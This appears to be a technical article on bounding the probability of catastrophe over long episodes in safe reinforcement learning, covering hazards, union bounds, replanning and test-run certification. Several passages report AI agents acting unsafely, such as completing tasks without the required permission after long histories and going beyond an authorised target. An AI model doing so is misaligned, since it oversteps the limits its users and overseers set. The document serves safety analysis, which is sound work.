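# Bounding the risk of catastrophe over long episodes in random, dangerous environments

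## What a guarantee over a whole episode says, and when it says nothing

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a program that steers a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to avoid irreparable outcomes, such as a drone flown into a wall or a wiped database. Researchers apply this requirement either to single actions or to a whole run of the agent. A trajectory-level guarantee is a proved lower bound on the probability that the whole run ends without any such outcome or, equivalently, a proved upper bound on the risk that one occurs.

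These guarantees weaken as runs get longer. An agent that takes a tiny risk at every step takes a much larger one over ten thousand steps, and simply adding up the per-step risks soon gives a bound like "the risk is at most 1". Such a bound is called vacuous because it is true but rules nothing out. A bound can be vacuous because catastrophe is almost certain, or only because the calculation was crude. Telling these cases apart takes a few definitions and very little mathematics.

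### States, policies and catastrophes

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function that gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. An episode is one complete run, measured in steps, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in that run. The horizon, T, is the number of steps a guarantee must cover. The starting state, the policy and the transition function together determine the probability of each trajectory.

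In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state in an episode lies inside a safe set. They trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and for the drone the safe set is roughly "not touching an obstacle". They also point out that this requirement differs from the more common limit on an episode's expected total cost. Suppose each step outside the safe set costs 1. One policy spends 100 steps outside in one episode out of a hundred and none in the others, while a second policy spends exactly one step outside in every episode. Both have an expected cost of 1, but the risk of leaving the safe set during an episode is 0.01 under the first policy and 1 under the second. A strict enough cost limit can still bound this risk, because the probability of at least one unsafe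 step is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including fairly small ones such as a serious medical error or a crashed robotic vehicle. The natural way to model irreparable harm in a Markov decision process is as an absorbing state, which the agent never leaves after entering. This is also convenient because an episode can then contain at most one catastrophe, so "nothing went wrong in T steps" and "the agent is not in the catastrophe state after step T" describe the same event.

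### From the risk of a step to the risk of an episode

The hazard at step t, written h(t), is the probability of catastrophe at that step given that none has happened before. The survival probability S(T) is the probability that the agent gets through T steps without catastrophe. To survive two steps, the agent must survive the first, with probability 1 − h(1), and then, having done so, survive the second, with probability 1 − h(2). Continuing in the same way gives

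S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds exactly, even when the steps are not independent, because each hazard is conditional on having survived the earlier steps. Plaut and colleagues use it to define a learning problem in which the agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs, rather than their sum as in ordinary learning theory.

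Steps in an episode usually depend on each other. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied language-model agents that receive a safety rule early in a conversation ("ask before deleting any email") and return to the task much later. When the rule appeared only in the earlier history, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of cases after a short history and in 12.4% after a long one. Its hazard evidently depended on the history. The product formula still holds if h(t) is the average hazard over all histories that are still safe at step t, each weighted by how often the policy produces it. If the hazard is at least ε on every safe history, the risk after n chances to fail is at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, even when the steps are dependent.

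The formula fails without the condition "given that none has happened before", which robot planners have often left out. They take the probability of collision at each of a series of points along a path, regardless of what happened at earlier points, and then add these probabilities or multiply their complements. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, compared both shortcuts with simulation. On one two-dimensional test course, the true collision risk was about 1%. Adding gave about 23% and multiplying about 20%, while a version with approximate conditional probabilities gave 2%. The shortcuts overestimate the risk because a robot that has drifted into an obstacle at one point is usually still in it at the next, so they count the same accident again. Placing the points closer together makes the error worse.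 As the spacing approaches zero, the sum goes to infinity and the product gives a risk of 1, even for a safe path.

Adding up step risks is nevertheless legitimate as an upper bound. The probability that catastrophe strikes exactly at step t is S(t − 1) × h(t): the agent has to get that far, and then fail. The risk of the episode is the sum of these terms over all steps. Since S(t − 1) is never more than 1, leaving it out can only make the sum larger, and so

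risk ≤ h(1) + h(2) + … + h(T).

This is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality. It loses accuracy because the sum counts the hazard of step 9,000 in full, even if half of all episodes have ended in catastrophe long before then.

### An agent with a hazard of one in ten thousand

If an agent's hazard is 0.0001 at every step, its survival probability over T steps is 0.9999 to the power T. The union bound guarantees a survival probability of at least 1 − 0.0001 × T, or 0 once that expression goes negative.

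| Horizon (steps) | True survival probability | Survival guaranteed by the union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | 0 |

At 1,000 steps the bound is tight, meaning close to the true value, so refining it would help little. At 10,000 steps the hazards add up to exactly 1 and the bound is vacuous, although the agent survives in more than a third of its episodes. A better calculation would give a useful guarantee here. At 100,000 steps the last column shows the same zero, but only about one episode in 22,000 ends without catastrophe, so a useful guarantee would require a safer agent.

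*Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that an agent keeps its distance from danger for n steps with probability at least 1 − α − nq, where α is the chance that it misjudges the situation at the start and q is the chance that its prediction fails at any given step. If α is 0.05 and q is 0.01, this bound falls to zero at step 95.

The same arithmetic, worked backwards, gives the largest risk per step that a designer can allow. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (Wang and Gros, 2021) derives it for a mission of N steps that must succeed with probability S. By the union bound, each step must be safe with probability at least (N − 1)/N + S/N. For 10,000 steps and a success rate of 0.9, that is 0.99999, or a risk of one in a hundred thousand per step, which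 is a tenth of the example agent's. Wang and Gros object that this requirement soon demands near-certainty at every step. The objection is fair when failures are correlated. With a constant hazard, though, the exact product would allow a risk of 0.0000105 per step instead of the union bound's 0.00001, so the requirement is strict almost entirely because the mission is long.

A constant hazard is a simplification. It implies a half-life, which is about 6,930 steps for the example agent. Toby Ord suggested that AI agents have a half-life in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), which models a task as a series of steps, any of which can end the attempt, and measures the task's length by the time a human would need. A failure in this model means not finishing the task, which need not be a catastrophe. Ord gave up the hypothesis in 2026, after later curve fits suggested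 that the hazard falls as a task goes on. But Zhao proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that such curves cannot show whether the hazard falls within a task, because a mixture of tasks with different constant hazards produces the same falling curve.

Suppose half of all tasks have a hazard of 0.0002 per step and the other half have none. The average hazard starts at 0.0001, as in the example. After 10,000 steps, most of the surviving runs are on harmless tasks, so the average hazard among them has dropped to about 0.000024, though no task has become safer. Overall survival is then 0.57, compared with 0.37 in the example. That figure is correct for a task drawn at random, but survival on a dangerous task is only 0.14. Zhao also found, in four experiments with two open models, that asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the steps that both versions shared.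 If catastrophic errors follow the same pattern, the hazard at step 50 depends on the length of the whole job, and short trial runs would understate the hazard in longer jobs.

### Safe at each step, safe for each plan, safe for the episode

The example agent is 99.99% safe at each step but almost certain to fail within 100,000 steps. A reader who sees only the first figure could easily mistake it for the safety of the whole episode. Wang and Gros use "stage-wise safety" when the probability refers to one moment and "mission-wide safety" when it refers to the entire run. Much of the literature instead uses "joint chance constraint", but *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) warns that some authors use that term for the first and others for the second. Readers can tell which is meant by checking whether "for all t" is inside or outside the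 probability in the formula. If it is inside, the probability covers the whole episode. If it is outside, there is a separate probability for each step, and these still have to be combined.

A safety filter checks each action before the agent carries it out. If the filter can prove that no action it permits ever leads out of the safe set, the hazard is zero and the episode's length does not matter. If it lets through one bad action in ten thousand, the table above applies.

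A guarantee about each plan is easier to mistake for a guarantee about the whole episode, because a plan looks so much like an episode. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) gives an example with a robot that must pass obstacles whose exact positions it does not know. The robot may only follow plans with a collision risk below 0.3. Its first plan meets that limit, and nearly all of the plan's risk lies at the first obstacle. Once the robot has passed that obstacle, the rest of the route has very little risk, so the robot switches to a shorter, riskier plan that is still below 0.3. Every plan it follows meets the limit, but its probability of colliding during the episode is 0.51.

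The number comes from the product formula: 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. Once the robot has survived the first obstacle, it no longer counts the first risk when it makes its next plan. After five such rounds, the probability of survival would be 0.17, even though every plan stayed within the limit. In effect, the total risk now depends on the number of plans, which takes the place of the horizon.

Axelrod and colleagues fix the rule by requiring the risk already taken plus the risk still ahead to stay below the limit at all times. A robot that took a risk of nearly 0.3 at the first obstacle can then take almost no more on a bolder route. Wang and Gros instead compare each new plan with the old one from the robot's present position, and require the new plan's chance of finishing safely to be at least some fraction γ of the old plan's. The chance of surviving the whole mission is then at least the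 original guarantee multiplied by all the γs. In the robot's case, the old plan would have been nearly safe from there on and the new one succeeds with probability 0.7, so γ is 0.7 and the bound is 0.7 × 0.7, the same 0.49 as before. If γ is fixed at 1, the robot can replan any number of times without weakening the original guarantee.

Even a genuine whole-episode guarantee bounds the risk only as assessed at the start, and the risk from a later point in the episode can be higher. Wang and Gros show that the remaining probability of success, averaged over the runs that are still safe, stays at least as high as the original guarantee, but in an unlucky run it can be far lower. Axelrod and colleagues give the example of a robot that flips a coin and takes a path with risk 1.5ε on heads and 0.5ε on tails. Its overall risk is ε, which meets the guarantee, but half the time it sets off on a path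 known to exceed the limit. They regard this as cheating and want the limit to hold under every sequence of observations. Whether that is right seems to depend on the use. An insurer with a fleet of robots cares about the average risk, while a person standing next to a robot that flipped heads cares about the risk of the path it is on.

### When one safe run is enough

Every step so far has carried a fresh chance of failure, but this is not true in a deterministic environment. *STORI* (Barsainyan, Lim and Liu, 2025) defines such an environment as one where the current state and the action fully determine the next state. If the policy is also deterministic, each hazard is either 0 or 1, and a single trial shows which. An agent that has found a safe path from the start can repeat the same actions in every later episode with no added risk. If the path leads back to a state it has already visited,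 the agent can also repeat the loop indefinitely within one episode. In a random environment, a safe run gives much less assurance. After 10,000 steps without catastrophe, the example agent's probability of surviving the next 10,000 is still 0.368.

Experiments on Atari games show how much this difference can matter. The Arcade Learning Environment, a widely used set of Atari games for testing agents, was originally deterministic. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes a program named the Brute that exploits this by recording the sequences of actions it has tried and replaying the best one. On the game Asterix, the Brute scored 6,909 points, while DQN, a neural network that chooses its moves from the screen, scored 3,501. With "sticky actions", which make the game repeat the previous action in place of the new one with probability 0.25 at each step, the Brute scored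 only 308 and DQN 3,123. On Space Invaders, the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148. These scores don't measure catastrophes, but a safety argument of the form "this route worked last time" also depends on the environment responding to the same actions in the same way.

Randomness that acts only once falls between the two extremes. In the navigation problem of Axelrod and colleagues, the obstacles do not move, but the robot has imperfect knowledge of where they are. For each obstacle, they compute a region that contains it with high probability. If the robot stays out of all these regions, its lifetime risk is at most the sum of the probabilities that each obstacle extends outside its region. Because the obstacles' positions are random only once, this union bound has one term per obstacle and does not grow with the number of steps. The same guarantee holds even if the robot drives around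 in the free space for a year.

### What a claim must state before anyone can bound it

A guarantee starts by defining the bad event as a specific set of states or actions. Shen and colleagues include both forbidden actions and unacceptable results, and once a run enters the forbidden region, it counts as unsafe whatever happens later. The definition must also specify when to check for the bad event because, as Janson and colleagues note, a path can pass every test at its waypoints and still hit an obstacle between two of them.

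A guarantee also needs a horizon, measured in a stated unit. The unit can be steps, but Shen and colleagues count safety-critical opportunities instead of turns of conversation, which makes sense for an agent that chats for hours and deletes files only twice a day. Multiplying a hazard per opportunity by a number of turns gives a meaningless result. As the replanning robot shows, limiting the risk of each plan does not limit the risk over the whole episode unless the number of plans is also limited.

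The source of randomness determines how the step risks combine, and it is the item authors most easily leave implicit. Barsainyan and colleagues distinguish noise that corrupts the agent's actions, random events outside its control, rules that drift over time, and gaps in what the agent can observe. They caution that an agent robust to one of these may not be robust to another. Under drift, for instance, the hazard changes from one month to the next. The probability in a guarantee may also refer to training rather than to episodes. Mestres and colleagues prove that their constraint holds approximately throughout K rounds of training with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄. Here δ̄ accounts for unlucky training data and is additional to the risk δ that the finished policy may take in each episode.

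The last component is the tolerated risk, a number for the whole episode. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard form, in which the probability that any state up to the horizon is unsafe must not exceed a threshold ξ. For the example agent, a complete claim would read: "From this starting state, under this policy, with an independent chance of failure of 0.0001 at each step, the probability of entering the catastrophe state within 1,000 steps is at most 0.1." This follows directly from the union bound. The same claim would be false for 10,000 steps, because the risk is then 0.63.

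## Checking whether the risk itself grows, or only the bound

When an upper bound on the risk of an episode is 1, the first step is to compute a lower bound on the same risk. If the lower bound is also near 1, the risk itself is high, and only changing the agent or its surroundings can reduce it. If the lower bound is well below 1, a better calculation may still produce a useful guarantee.

Suppose engineers know only that an agent's hazard lies between 0.00001 and 0.0001 at every step. Over 10,000 steps, the union bound on its risk is 1, but the true risk lies between 0.095 and 0.63, so the agent may well be usable. Over a million steps, the true risk is at least 0.99995, so the agent is unusable.

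With correct hazards, the union bound is never very loose. Let H be the sum of the hazards over the episode, so that the union bound is simply H. Because 1 − x is never more than e⁻ˣ, the product formula also gives a survival probability of at most e⁻ᴴ. Together,

1 − e⁻ᴴ ≤ risk ≤ H.

The union bound becomes vacuous when H reaches 1, but the true risk is already at least 0.63 by then. A bound much looser than this must have lost accuracy elsewhere, usually because someone used hazards that were too high or discarded information about the system.

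*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) reviews a common bound that can grow with the length of the episode even when the risk does not. Each state has a safety margin, which is never negative inside the safe set and never exceeds some maximum. The bound assumes that the margin after each step is, on average, at least α times its value before the step. For a robot that starts at the maximum margin, the risk over K steps is then at most 1 − αᴷ. With α = 0.99, that is 0.63 after 100 steps and 0.99 after 500. But a robot with no random disturbances can meet the same assumption, and its margin then never drops below zero, so its true risk is 0 at every horizon. The bound still rises towards 1 because it uses only the average change in the margin.

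*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) provides a second case, a bound on the error that comes from multiplying step success rates as if the steps were independent. For 20 steps with a hazard of 0.1, the bound exceeds 1 once the correlation at each step reaches about 0.13, although two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. An exact formula for the same error stays valid at every length.

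Standard methods can give a lower bound on the risk for systems with known equations of motion. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) reviews one that uses a function of the state with a fixed maximum, whose expected value rises while the system is in the safe set. Suppose it rises by at least 0.01 per step on average and can never get more than 20 above its starting value. The system then spends at most 2,000 steps in the safe set on average, so its chance of lasting 10,000 steps is at most 0.2. *Finite-time Safety and Reach-avoid Verification of Stochastic Discrete-time Systems* (2024) gives conditions for both upper and lower bounds over a fixed number of steps. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) gives conditions for both when a neural-network controller runs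 without a time limit.

### When catastrophe is certain in the end

In their October 2026 paper, Shen and colleagues prove a result that requires knowing only a lower limit on the hazard. If the hazard at the kth opportunity for catastrophe is at least εₖ after every history that has been safe so far, and the sum ε₁ + ε₂ + … is infinite, then catastrophe eventually happens with probability 1.

The proof is short. To survive n opportunities, the agent must survive the first n − 1 and then the nth. Whatever safe history it arrives with, it survives the nth with probability at most 1 − εₙ. Hence S(n) ≤ (1 − εₙ) × S(n − 1), and repeating this down to the first opportunity gives

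S(n) ≤ (1 − ε₁) × (1 − ε₂) × … × (1 − εₙ).

By the inequality used above, the right-hand side is at most e to the power −(ε₁ + … + εₙ). This bound tends to zero if the sum grows without limit. An agent that survives forever also survives the first n opportunities for every n, so in that case its probability of surviving forever is zero.

If the lower limit is the same ε at every opportunity, the product gives the earlier bound, a risk of at least 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, whether or not the steps are independent. If the limits vary, the risk is at least 95% once their sum reaches 3.

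The n in the formula counts opportunities for catastrophe, which may be far fewer than steps. If an agent runs for 10,000 steps but deletes files only 20 times, with a hazard of 0.01 at each deletion and none elsewhere, its risk is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 0.18. Setting n to 10,000 would wrongly make the risk almost 1.

A measured failure rate also can't be used as ε without further argument. In the long-history tests of Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.5 completed 12.4% of tasks unsafely. If every such task had at least a 12.4% chance of failure, whatever had happened before, the risk over ten tasks would be at least 73%. But 12.4% is an average over 103 scenarios. If the model always failed in the same few scenarios and never in the others, the risk over ten repetitions of a randomly chosen scenario would be only 12.4%.

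### Noise that no controller can contain

In control theory, a persistent hazard usually comes from unbounded noise. Cosner and colleagues give a minimal example. The state is a number that must stay between −1 and 1. At each step the controller picks any target, and the next state is that target plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best target is 0, and even then the noise carries the state out of the safe region with probability 0.32. This probability is a hazard floor, meaning a positive hazard that no available policy can get below. The probability of surviving ten steps is therefore at most 0.022.

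A wider safe region lowers the floor on the risk but never removes it. Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues (2023) explain in *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* that a large enough disturbance from the tail of the distribution will eventually push the system out in a single step. How long this takes depends on the width of the region. The following figures are for the same system under the best possible control.

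| Distance from centre to edge, in standard deviations | Hazard floor per step | Risk after 10,000 steps | Risk after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0027 | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| 4 | 0.000063 | 0.47 | almost 1 |
| 5 | 0.00000057 | 0.006 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.000000002 | 0.00002 | 0.002 |

All four systems eventually fail with probability 1, yet the last would be acceptable for most purposes. Certain eventual failure is therefore a poor reason to reject a design. The relevant risk is the probability that the system fails within the time it has to operate.

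The bottom row also depends on a part of the Gaussian curve that nobody has measured. *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization* (2025) points out that safety over an infinite horizon is possible only if the noise is bounded. *Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (2025) likewise mentions that permanent safety is possible in the special case where the noise's effect stays within a bounded set. Cutting the Gaussian off just short of six standard deviations would change the outcome of about one step in 500 million, but it would turn certain failure into permanent safety. A floor that comes from an assumed tail is a property of the model, so engineers should check whether real gusts or sensor errors can be that large before redesigning anything.

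### Hazards that fall fast enough

A positive hazard at every step does not by itself make catastrophe certain. If the hazard at step t is 0.01/t², the hazards add up to only 0.0164, and the survival probability stays above 0.983 however long the episode lasts. If the hazard is 0.01/t, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. But the sum grows so slowly that the survival probability is still about 0.87 after a million steps and takes roughly 7 × 10²⁹ steps to fall to one half.

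Shen and colleagues give their own counterexample, in which the hazards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. These add up to 1, so in the limit the union bound guarantees only that the probability of survival is at least 0. The true probability of surviving forever is 0.29.

The blog post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that even a well-designed AI can't be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1, because there is a tiny probability that cosmic rays will flip exactly the bits that make it dangerous. Some readers took this to mean that disaster was certain, and the author had to explain that it meant only that the probability of disaster was above zero. One commenter added that there is only a finite time in the universe for the bits to flip.

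Even if the hazard falls over time, eventual failure can still be certain, because the hazards can have an infinite sum. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepts curves with a hazard proportional to about t to the power −0.4 as a better description of AI agents than a constant hazard. Those hazards have an infinite sum. If an agent completes a task half the time, these curves give it a success rate of about 6% on a task ten times as long, compared with 0.1% for a constant hazard. On a task a hundred times as long as the original, they give 0.002%. No finite set of test runs can show whether the sum of all future hazards is finite, because two hazard curves can match over every step anyone has observed and differ afterwards.

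### Regions that are safe once reached

An agent can also avoid the result by reaching a place where the hazard is exactly zero. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, prove that this is the only way for a wide class of systems. Each is a fixed system with continuous dynamics and a closed, bounded safe set. The noise has the same distribution at every step, stays within a known bounded range and can come arbitrarily close to any value in that range. Such a system has a positive chance of staying safe forever from some starting state if and only if the safe set contains a robust invariant set, which is a region that no disturbance in the range can push the system out of. *Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (2014) expresses a similar idea by requiring an "attractor"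 inside the safe set.

The result follows the same logic as the proof above. If there is no such region, then from every state some run of bad luck leads out of the safe set. Because the set is closed and bounded, the system leaves it within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability, whatever state it starts in. Each block of that many steps is then one opportunity with a constant ε. So a hazard like 0.01/t² can arise only if the system has a safe region to drift into or if something keeps changing, as it does in an agent that learns.

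Where a safe region exists, only the journey to it carries risk. Wu and colleagues measure progress towards the region with a score that must grow by a fixed factor at each step, except with probability ε. If the factor is 1.1 and the score can grow at most tenfold on the way, the journey takes at most 25 steps. With ε = 0.001, the probability of staying safe forever is at least 0.999²⁵, or 0.975. This bound does not depend on the mission's length. Wu and colleagues obtain ε from samples of the noise, so the guarantee also has a small probability of being based on misleading samples.

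### When failures cluster in some sessions

So far the lower limit on the hazard has applied to every episode, but some sessions may be completely safe and others bad. In the earlier example, where half of all tasks were harmless, overall survival was 0.57 after 10,000 steps. It falls to 0.51 after 20,000 steps and then levels off at 0.5, the share of safe tasks. This kind of correlation raises the average survival probability, but not the probability of surviving a bad session.

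*Beyond pass@1* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that positively correlated errors make long tasks fail faster than independent ones because correlation increases the variance of the number of failures. A two-step case refutes the paper's proposed inequality. If each step fails with probability 0.1 and the covariance of the failures is 0.01, both steps succeed with probability 0.82, which is above both the paper's ceiling of 0.811 and the 0.81 expected under independence. The higher variance here means that the same average number of failures falls in fewer runs, so more runs have none. With three or more steps, positive correlation between pairs can raise or lower the chance that every step succeeds. But if each session has its own constant hazard, the overall success rate is never lower than it would be under independence.

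There is some evidence of clustering in AI agents. Zhao cites an analysis of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which repeated runs of the same task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) reports results from Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into loops from which it rarely recovered. The Vending-Bench results are weaker evidence of clustering than they seem, because a constant hazard of entering such a loop would also produce many good runs and a few ruined ones, and the good runs would go bad too if they lasted long enough.

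Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, make a much stronger claim about sessions. They argue that AI agents need environments designed to respond predictably, because a chain of k steps that each succeed with probability δ succeeds with probability only δᵏ. At δ = 0.9, six steps succeed 53% of the time. They allow for hidden conditions that last a whole session and make its steps succeed or fail together, but conclude that the probability of success still falls to zero exponentially unless a positive share of sessions is deterministic, meaning that every step is certain to succeed.

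This claim is right in the important case where all steps in a session have the same success probability, because every session with a probability below 1 eventually fails and only the deterministic ones are left. It is false in general. If step i fails with probability 0.01/i², no step is certain to succeed, yet the probability that the whole chain succeeds never falls below about 0.984, however long the chain is. Even when the success rate does fall, it need not fall exponentially. If δ is constant within each session but spread evenly between 0 and 1 across sessions, the success rate over k steps is 1/(k + 1). For 100 steps that is about 1%, whereas raising the average rate of 0.5 to the 100th power gives less than one in 10³⁰.

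The first counterexample can arise when an agent retries failed steps. Ding and Wang argue that retries cannot rescue a long chain, but they assume a limited number of retries. Suppose each attempt fails independently with probability 0.1 and the agent can see when it has failed. Allowing two attempts at the first step, rising slowly to 14 at step one million, is enough to keep the failure probability of step i at or below 0.01/i². Retrying works for a search that returns a stale price, but a catastrophe by definition allows no second attempt. Exponential collapse follows if the hazard stays above some fixed positive level in every session, which is the condition in the theorem of Shen and colleagues.

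### Loose bound, reducible risk or hazard floor

The check starts with the policy in use and the number of opportunities it will meet. If the upper bound on the policy's risk is near 1 and the lower bound is small, the true risk could still be high or low, since the lower bound may be small only because ε was estimated cautiously. A sharper analysis or data from test runs is needed to narrow the range. If the upper bound then falls to an acceptable level, the original bound was loose and the agent can stay as it is.

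If the lower bound is near 1, the risk is real, and the next step is to check whether any other available policy has a lower hazard. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with illustrative numbers. An agent starts without errors and makes an undetected error with probability 0.03 per step. While the error persists, each step brings irreversible failure with probability 0.05 and recovery with probability r. Wang and colleagues compare r = 0 with r = 0.25 over 100 steps. The same equations cover a longer horizon and the best possible recovery, r = 0.95, at which no error lasts more than one step.

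| Recovery probability r | Long-run hazard per step | Survival after 100 steps | Survival after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.11 | almost 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.0046 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.95 | 0.0015 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

An agent in the top row faces a real risk that can be reduced. Over 100 steps, better error detection raises its survival probability from 0.11 to as much as 0.87, while refining the bound would not change that probability. An agent in the bottom row has reached a hazard floor if its designers can change only r. If they require a survival probability of 0.9, no policy available to them can run for more than about 73 steps. For a longer episode, they would have to make errors rarer or less often fatal, which means changing one of the two numbers that the model holds fixed.

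## Measuring risk from test runs

The calculations so far began with known hazards. Engineers rarely know the hazards for a new agent, but they can run it many times in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody, and count the episodes that end in catastrophe. They can use this count to bound the risk of a whole episode without a model of the environment.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent completes N independent episodes without a catastrophe. If its true risk per episode were above ε, the probability of this would be below (1 − ε)ᴺ. Engineers can therefore conclude with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ that the risk is at most ε. For example, 299 episodes without a catastrophe give 95% confidence that the risk is at most 1%. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on the risk is roughly 3/N. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) uses this result to certify a policy before training it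 for a new task.

The confidence level describes the test, not the particular agent. About one in twenty agents with a risk just above 1% would pass by luck. If a company tests only such agents, every agent that passes still has a risk above 1%.

A failure rate of 0% means little without the number of runs. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48%. Zero failures in 50 cases would put the upper limit on the true rate at 5.8% with 95% confidence, and zero in 3,000 cases would put it at 0.1%.

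Good agents often fail such a test. With a true risk of 0.5%, half the permitted level, an agent gets through 299 episodes without a catastrophe only 22% of the time. An agent needs a true risk of about 0.035% to pass nine times out of ten.

### Runs with failures and the scenario approach

If k of the N episodes fail, the same reasoning applies to the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. For an agent with risk ε, this is

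β = Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i episodes out of N. The risk is then at most ε with confidence 1 − β. To show a risk of at most 1% at 95% confidence, engineers need 299 episodes with no failure, 473 with one or 628 with two.

Testers have to fix the number of episodes in advance. Suppose they plan 299, see one failure, and extend the test to 473, passing the agent if it doesn't fail again. This gives an agent with a 1% risk per episode a second way to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5% to 7.6%. Restarting the count after every failure is worse, because any agent that can survive an episode will eventually complete 299 in a row without a failure.

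In control theory, these bounds belong to the scenario approach, which Cloete and colleagues trace to work by Calafiore and Campi in 2006. Each sampled run is a scenario. The approach also covers the harder problem of using the same scenarios to choose a design and to certify it. If the designer adjusts d numbers by convex optimisation until every scenario is safe, the sum for β runs from 0 to d − 1. Tuning three numbers therefore requires 628 clean scenarios, as many as an untuned design needs when two runs fail. This method doesn't work for a neural network with millions of weights, because its training is not convex and the number of scenarios would be enormous. Engineers can instead freeze the trained network and test it on fresh runs, for which the simple formula holds.

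In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) use labelled trajectories both to certify a policy and to find where it needs more training. They label each trajectory as a whole, so the safety rule can depend on something no single state reveals, such as a vehicle's average speed. A neural network compresses the images the agent saw into a short list of numbers. Two linear functions of these numbers define a strict safe region, which tolerates few violations, and a more lenient one around it. Prashant and Easwaran train the agent further from starting points that tend to lead to the doubtful states between the two boundaries, then repeat the certification.

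Tests of the method used 1,000 trajectories and an allowed error of 0.001. For Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the estimated range for the probability of a violation narrowed from 0.11–0.41 to 0.09–0.18. For CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, it narrowed from 0.21–0.48 to 0.10–0.15. Ordinary further training left Ant at 0.20–0.45. The method's extra training evidently helped, but Ant's risk could still be as high as 18%, which is far too high for most dangerous work.

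Prashant and Easwaran's shortcut formula can also underestimate ε. With one adjustable number and no failures, it gives ε = 0, although a finite test can't prove perfect safety. For 1,000 runs at the same confidence, the theorem behind the formula requires ε to be about 0.007. The published ranges may therefore be somewhat too low. Anyone reusing the method can avoid this error by solving the full inequality.

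### The cost in steps

The number of clean episodes engineers need is inversely proportional to the risk they want to rule out. The following figures are for 95% confidence.

| Risk per episode to be ruled out | Clean episodes needed | Steps, at 10,000 per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 290,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 3 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 30 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 300 million |

Confidence is much cheaper. Raising it from 95% to 99.9% for a risk of 1% takes 688 episodes instead of 299.

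If the hazard is constant, only the total number of steps counts, however engineers divide them into runs, so testing only the first 1,000 steps saves almost no effort. A risk of 1% over 10,000 steps corresponds to a risk of 0.1005% over 1,000 steps, and ruling that out takes 2,981 clean short runs. That is 2.98 million steps, practically the same as with full-length runs. Short runs do finish sooner when many computers work in parallel.

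Tests of 1,000 steps also leave steps 1,001 to 10,000 untested. An agent with no hazard in its first 1,000 steps and a hazard of 0.001 at every later step would pass every short test but fail in 99.99% of full episodes.

The short test is valid as long as the average hazard among runs that are still safe does not rise during the episode, even if the hazard is not constant. Each later block of 1,000 steps is then no more dangerous than the first, so the probability of surviving 10,000 steps is at least the tenth power of the probability of surviving 1,000. The test overestimates the risk if the hazard falls, and can underestimate it if the hazard rises.

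### What success rates say about a constant hazard

The most data on how AI agents perform on longer tasks comes from METR's software tasks. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes humans, at which METR's fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

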